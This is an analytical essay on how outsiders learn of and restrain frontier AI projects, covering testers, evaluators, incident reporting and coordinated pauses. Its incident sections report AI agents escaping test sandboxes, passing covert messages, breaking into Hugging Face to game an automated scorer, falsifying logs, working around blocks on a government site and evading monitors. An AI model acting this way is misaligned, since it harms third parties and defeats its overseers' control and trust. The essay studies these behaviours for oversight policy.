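Most people who might want to restrain an AI project know too little about it to act. The developer knows what it is training, how the model behaves in tests and what has gone wrong, and it usually decides who else finds out. Outsiders who obtain this information, or who tell the developer something it missed, can sometimes change the project even if they have no power to stop it.

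A developer complies when G − pC < S. News of an overlooked danger lowers G, the developer's gain from proceeding. News that reaches a regulator or court raises p, the chance that someone acts, and publicity that drives away customers raises C, the developer's loss.

Suppose a release is worth 10 to a developer and holding the model back is worth 4 (the numbers are invented). Nobody is threatening the developer, so it plans to release. An evaluator then shows that the model has a 20 per cent chance of causing damage of 40. If the developer would bear all the damage, the release is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2, and the developer holds the model back. If strangers would bear three quarters of it, the release is still worth 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, and the developer goes ahead, so the evaluator needs permission to tell someone else about the risk.

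| Channel | Who learns | When | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US or UK testing institute | Government testers | Usually shortly before release | Advise the developer, inform other officials |
| Test by a competitor | The competitor, then the public | After release, in the 2025 exchange | Publish agreed results |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | When a member decides to share | Protect their own models |
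| Incident report | The victim, a regulator or the public | Hours to months after the event | Repair the damage, investigate, sue |
| Whistleblower | A manager, an official or a journalist | At any stage | Investigate or publish |
| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator, then the company and the public | During training and internal use | Publish, within agreed limits |
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company and a committee of its board | From the end of 2026 | Ask managers to fix the problem |

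### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. If testers find a fault in an early checkpoint, the developer can still change the training, whereas a developer that learns of a fault days before launch will probably add a filter and release the model on schedule.

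In September 2025 OpenAI described what the two institutes had found in its products. CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI wanted these problems fixed as much as the testers did, so the testers only had to report them.

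Neither institute can block a release, but both can pass their findings to officials with more power. A developer that fears an order like the one Anthropic received in June now has a reason to show CAISI as little as possible. Refusing to take part is also risky, so most developers will probably keep cooperating but negotiate harder over which models they share.

### Competitors as testers

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary API and relaxed some outer safeguards so that the tests would measure the model itself. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their results in August.

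Anthropic tested the models in long, high-stakes simulations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse, resist shutdown or undermine oversight. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that it was comparing findings because such scenarios can vary in too many ways for one team to explore. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 in most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude was good at resisting attempts to override its instructions but less good at resisting some jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

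Anthropic also reported that a competing model had done better than its own, which is easier to believe than a report of faults because it goes against Anthropic's interest as a competitor. The exchange covered only models already on sale, so it could not delay a release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

Reports about a competitor are more troubling when they go straight to a government. Amazon, which warned about Fable, invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models. Officials could reduce the temptation to exaggerate if, before acting, they had a neutral tester reproduce the fault and then checked whether other developers' models have it too.

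AI companies can share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the member companies agreed to share information about flaws in models and safeguards, about threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and about capabilities that could cause serious harm. A company that hears of a new jailbreak can protect its own model before attackers try the method on it.

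The Forum cannot compel a member to report anything, and a company may keep quiet about a weakness that would embarrass it or help a competitor. Outsiders see little of what the members exchange. Antitrust law also limits what members can do with the information they share. Competitors can warn each other about a flaw, but an agreement to hold back their products could look like a cartel.

### The attack on Hugging Face

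The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began as a test inside OpenAI. Researchers were measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. They intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

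OpenAI had missed several chances to stop them. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity overloaded an internal system. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

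Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, with the help of its own AI-based monitoring. It fixed the flaws, told the police and published a notice on 16 July. Its staff knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that they did not know which model the agents used. When the staff investigated, they first tried other companies' commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

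Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. This reply made OpenAI realise it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

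Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out who was behind the attack by comparing what they knew. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI had evidence of misbehaving agents but did not know where they had been. If Hugging Face had kept the break-in secret, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect it to the agents.

### What the outside investigators found

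OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control them, to investigate. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

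In July, OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce acceptable answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating. Better protection for the answers would therefore have done little to stop them. Some agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, so a company that relies on its logs needs to know that agents may try to alter them.

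The investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) covered only 7 to 13 July, although the agents had used message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned repairs would be enough. The investigators took no payment, and METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

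OpenAI locked away the internal model that had led the attack, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began to monitor the reasoning of its strongest models in all training and testing that involves tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training. It calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the outside investigators did not check this.

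OpenAI's disclosure led Alabama's attorney general to issue a subpoena and other states to ask the company to preserve documents. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Researchers had already warned that this could happen. In May, METR had published an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but nobody was required to act on it. The Decoder reports that the assessment documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the industry.

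### Eighty-four days of silence in Australia

On 18 June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. While researching medical spending, it worked around repeated blocks until it reached files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI therefore took about 55 days to discover the breach and another 29 to notify the agency.

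The notice was an email to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents from the Australian parliament, shows that staff read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

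Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government began an investigation, asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and set up a taskforce whose findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It could have sent the website's owner, the only person able to repair the flaw, a short private warning in August and the details later. The risk that attackers could still use the flaw may justify delaying a public announcement, but it doesn't justify keeping the flaw from the owner.

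OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it, but the victim had already found and announced the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. In the Australian case, only OpenAI knew about the incident. A company's report matters most when no one else knows, and that is also when the company is most likely to delay it, which is a good argument for a legal deadline.

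Existing deadlines would not have helped Australia much. California's 15-day deadline applies mostly to incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic danger, so a breach of a statistics website may not count. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. It puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", which requires an initial notice "as soon as possible" but sets no fixed number of days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

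A strict duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a company that expects a fine for every discovery may search less. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with a company that reports within days and severe with one that conceals what it knows.

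### Employees who speak up

Employees can disclose risks that their company keeps secret. California's frontier AI law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees in other roles do not get this protection, though general state law still covers them when they report lawbreaking. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

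Confidential information about a project is harder to share when the project is legal. Federal law lets a person give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. But a dangerous training run may not break any law, and an employee who describes it to a journalist could lose their job and face a lawsuit.

OpenAI has a mixed record on information sharing. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they were apparently dismissed for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if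 OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model that the company gave them or reviewed a report it had written. They could still be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

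An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and giving them offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would see a project during training and internal use, stages that most laws and contracts do not cover.

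Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. By mid-October it had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, and had encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR can then tell readers what kind of information it left out and whether it agrees with the removal.

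This is a reasonable answer to the trade-secret objection, because readers can learn that a safeguard failed without knowing how Anthropic designs its models. A company might label an embarrassing fact a design detail to withhold it, but that is harder when an evaluator can publicly disagree.

OpenAI has kept tighter control. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. The researchers were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and that the researchers could not independently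 reveal the removals and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded evaluations. A six-person team from Apollo Research is spending four months at the company studying whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

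Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics, including the three dismissed researchers, say this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The critics are right about the gap, but Apollo and METR can examine training while OpenAI can still correct it, which very few outsiders had done before.

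AI companies also fear that evaluators will leak secrets to competitors, and every extra person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft. The escorts and locked-down devices of the summer pilot reduce that risk, but an employee is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of an escort. Evaluators could work under supervision when they handle weights but talk to staff privately.

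Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The odds of finding rare misconduct by reading runs at random support his objection. If one run in 1,000 contains serious misconduct, evaluators who read 1,300 random runs have about a 73 per cent chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.999^1300). If the rate is one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.13 per cent. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack covered billions of runs. Evaluators working at that scale have to search with automated monitors, so they also need to test whether those monitors miss misconduct.

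Evaluators may also be less independent when the developer pays them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. A firm that expects to earn far more from selling a developer's products than from auditing the developer will be reluctant to offend it.

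METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to their models. This is better than being paid by the company it evaluates, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to arrange the next. Evaluators would depend less on individual companies for both money and access if all developers paid into a common fund and someone else, such as a regulator, assigned the evaluators.

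Evaluators cannot stop a project under any of these agreements. If METR discovered a dangerous training run at Anthropic, it could tell managers and publish a warning, but Anthropic could continue the run. A report that takes four months to prepare may also appear after the run has ended. To restrain the project in time, evaluators would need the right to alert a regulator or the board immediately, and the regulator or board would need the power to act.

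### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and the risk of a model breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator are both to check that the controls work. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

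Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls.
- Also by 31 January, it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

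The accord's signatories will easily find an external auditor, because they did not define independence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that they set no qualifications or test methods, did not require the government to approve the auditor, and did not promise to publish the results. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. The public should therefore be able to see in January who audits each company, but may not see the auditor's findings.

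The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses these dates breaks no law. It contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and his displeasure. After the June order against Anthropic, his displeasure is a serious threat, but only if he cares about the particular failure. Under the accord, a company should fix any dangerous fault an auditor finds, but it does not have to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime.

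Falsely claiming to comply could cost a developer more than openly failing to comply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. A developer that includes the accord's promises in the safety plan it publishes under California law would also risk a state penalty for breaking them.

In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden that included outside security testing and progress on information sharing. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn them into law over time. Until Congress does so, the commitments depend on the companies and on whoever is president. In late 2024 FedScoop asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep the commitments under Trump, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

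## Pressure on developers and conditional pauses among them

A developer that keeps a safety promise while its competitors ignore theirs may lose customers, staff and investors to them. Many people at AI companies say they would like to slow down, but few companies want to be the first to do it. Developers can address this by agreeing to pause on the condition that their competitors pause too, and employees, legislators and the public can put pressure on developers that keep racing.

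### Why a developer may not slow down alone

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

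Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and can then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It holds back only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ / e

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.25, it drops to 20 per cent.

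Adding more teams can also increase the danger, and so can letting teams know how capable they and their competitors are. Teams with this information take more risks, because a team that is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win. But teams in this model cannot make promises to each other.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model in which two developers race for a prize. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them. A developer that skips them works s times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. In a short race for a large prize, the developers do best collectively by taking precautions if this risk is above 1 − 1/s, but competition still favours skipping them until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping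 precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, individual and common interests conflict at any risk between about 33 and 78 per cent.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and the prize is worth 100 for each round of the race. Ignoring small earnings along the way, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 37.5 each. If only one is unsafe, that developer can expect 75 and the safe one gets nothing.

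Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one then skips the precautions, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment, though a developer that does this also slows itself. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to commit, but most developers willing to commit will also skip precautions when racing against it, so it cannot overtake a cautious competitor.

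Han and colleagues modeled developers who copy whoever does best. When individual and common interests conflicted, they found that commitments backed by punishment produced significantly more safety than punishment alone. When the risk was low, punishing every risk-taker held back useful work, while commitments left developers free to go fast.

However, the model leaves out harm to the public, because a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's own winnings. At a speed of 1.5, unsafe work therefore counts as the better outcome for society up to a one-in-three chance of disaster, a risk few people outside the industry would accept. The model also assumes that developers or an institution can tell who skipped the precautions.

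### A pause between two developers

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows what a pause needs. Developers A and B can each pause or race.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

A gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if B pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused.

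Now suppose they agree to pause, and a breach costs 2 when someone detects it. If the chance of detection is q, secret racing is worth 4 − 2q. Keeping the pause pays if

4 − 2q < 3

so detection has to be likelier than one half. This is the compliance condition G − pC < S with G = 4, C = 2 and S = 3. If a breach cost 4, a chance of detection just above one quarter would be enough.

A can impose the penalty itself, without a court. If A catches B racing and immediately resumes its own work, B's payoff falls from 4 to 2. But A has to find out early, because B keeps most of its advantage if it finishes a training run before A learns of the breach.

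A must also believe that B will pause. Let q be three quarters, so that racing against a paused competitor is worth 2.5, and let r be the chance that B pauses. Pausing unconditionally is worth 3r to A, and racing is worth 2.5r + 2(1 − r), so pausing is better only if A is more than 80 per cent sure that B will pause. If A instead pauses only when it sees that B has paused, the expected value is 3r + 2(1 − r), which is better than racing even if B probably won't pause. This is the main attraction of a conditional pause, though it works only if A can see whether B has paused.

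The payoffs also depend on what the developers believe about the danger. If B's leaders think winning the race could destroy their own company, or everyone, they may value racing alone at less than 3. The example then becomes Carlsmith's stag hunt.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI made an early conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Keeping the promise would remove a competitor from the race at its most dangerous point. But OpenAI decides whether another project qualifies, and a company that considers itself the most responsible developer will seldom decide that one does.

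*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, replaces this judgement with tests. The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
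5. The developers resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a conditional pause. In the weakest, only public pressure makes developers pause. In a stronger one, the developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, a law requires the tests and the pause.

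If developers agree that they will all pause when one of them reports a failed test, the one that reports it loses less ground to its competitors. But the agreement also gives a developer that is behind a reason to welcome a failed test, since the pause would hold back the leader. A shared auditor could address this problem by running the tests itself, as long as no single developer can choose or dismiss it.

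In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

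In the example, Anthropic had promised to accept a payoff of 0 if its competitors raced, so it is understandable that the company withdrew that promise. But its new condition concerns its own position in the race and gives competitors no reason to halt. They can even end an Anthropic pause by catching up.

A pledge to pause can also set a condition so demanding that nobody ever has to keep the pledge. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog had earlier called this a pledge the company would never have to keep. If a pause needs five competitors and each is independently 90 per cent likely to join, the chance that all five join is only about 59 per cent. A workable agreement would name the few developers close enough to the frontier to matter and let the others join later.

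### The antitrust problem

Competitors may be breaking the law if they agree to hold back their products. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example of a cartel. Individuals who violate the Act can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

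A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A judge might be more lenient toward a short pause for security work, which doesn't fix prices and has a plausible benefit, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test this.

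Developers have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk of a pause. Each can decide to pause on its own and publish its reasons, because similar decisions are lawful if there is no agreement behind them. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan but does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass a specific exemption, or order the pause itself so that competitors would not need an agreement.

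Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how urgently they need government help to address safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. ABC News reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI can adopt stricter tests by itself but takes a legal risk if it agrees with Anthropic on a date to stop their training runs. An exemption should cover only agreements of that kind and expire after a fixed period, because companies that meet to discuss pauses could easily go on to discuss prices.

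### Pressure from staff and politicians

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but they did not request a pause.

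The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, so the letter was closer to a joint admission that the companies could not solve the problem alone than to workers pressing their managers. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

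Other employees left, including Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. When he resigned in early September, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His warning drew wide attention, and within days several leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development.

Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so they have some influence even before they resign. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how he uses this influence on competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi likes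 the method but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to look like a good fit for Anthropic.

Congressional elections in November gave politicians their own reasons to act. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes legislators begging the speaker to keep the House in session so they could respond to the threat from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

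The influence of investors is harder to see. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A listed company has to answer to its shareholders for such setbacks, so a future pause may be harder to defend unless the company has warned them in advance.

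### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

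Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. By 2026 models could deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time to find out why the models misbehave. He believed even one or two more years before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment.

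His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Elon Musk agreed within an hour or so, Altman that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening. Their messages supported the direction but set no date or limit for any training run. Altman had the idea before the essay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported a day earlier that he had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause, possibly coordinated with competitors. But the public exchange made it easier for each company to believe that the others might slow down too, which raises r in the two-developer example.

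David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had defended the June order against Anthropic, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposals were just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour, or an election-season trick. This was a fair test, and both companies have since partly met it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

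OpenAI had already paused some of its training before the essay appeared. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company did so after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning intended for products, and it did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious cause, since Coxon had not yet resigned and OpenAI had found a serious fault in its own testing.

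The cause of the next pause is less clear. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, connects the pause to a series of security incidents. The 20 September incident explains why OpenAI stopped that run, but perhaps not why it stopped the others. Altman had publicly agreed to slow down eight days earlier, so continuing would have been embarrassing.

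OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The company's own tests seem to have been decisive. OpenAI could still use the model internally. By mid-November the company had returned to large-scale training, and METR began to examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far.

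Anthropic says its delay had no such trigger. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei writes that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no actual or suspected security incident led to the decision.

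Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow. It also began to train sensitive models on isolated clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company put general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Smaller research runs continued, and UA.News says they will make up for some of the lost time.

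The company also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Safety and security work may go ahead during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

It is unclear how much outside pressure contributed to Anthropic's delay. The company made the decision during months of public alarm, but its leaders had also been warning about these dangers for years, and a reputation for caution helps it recruit. Any of these could have been reason enough. Anthropic was probably not responding to a competitor's promise, since no other company had agreed to delay pretraining by then.

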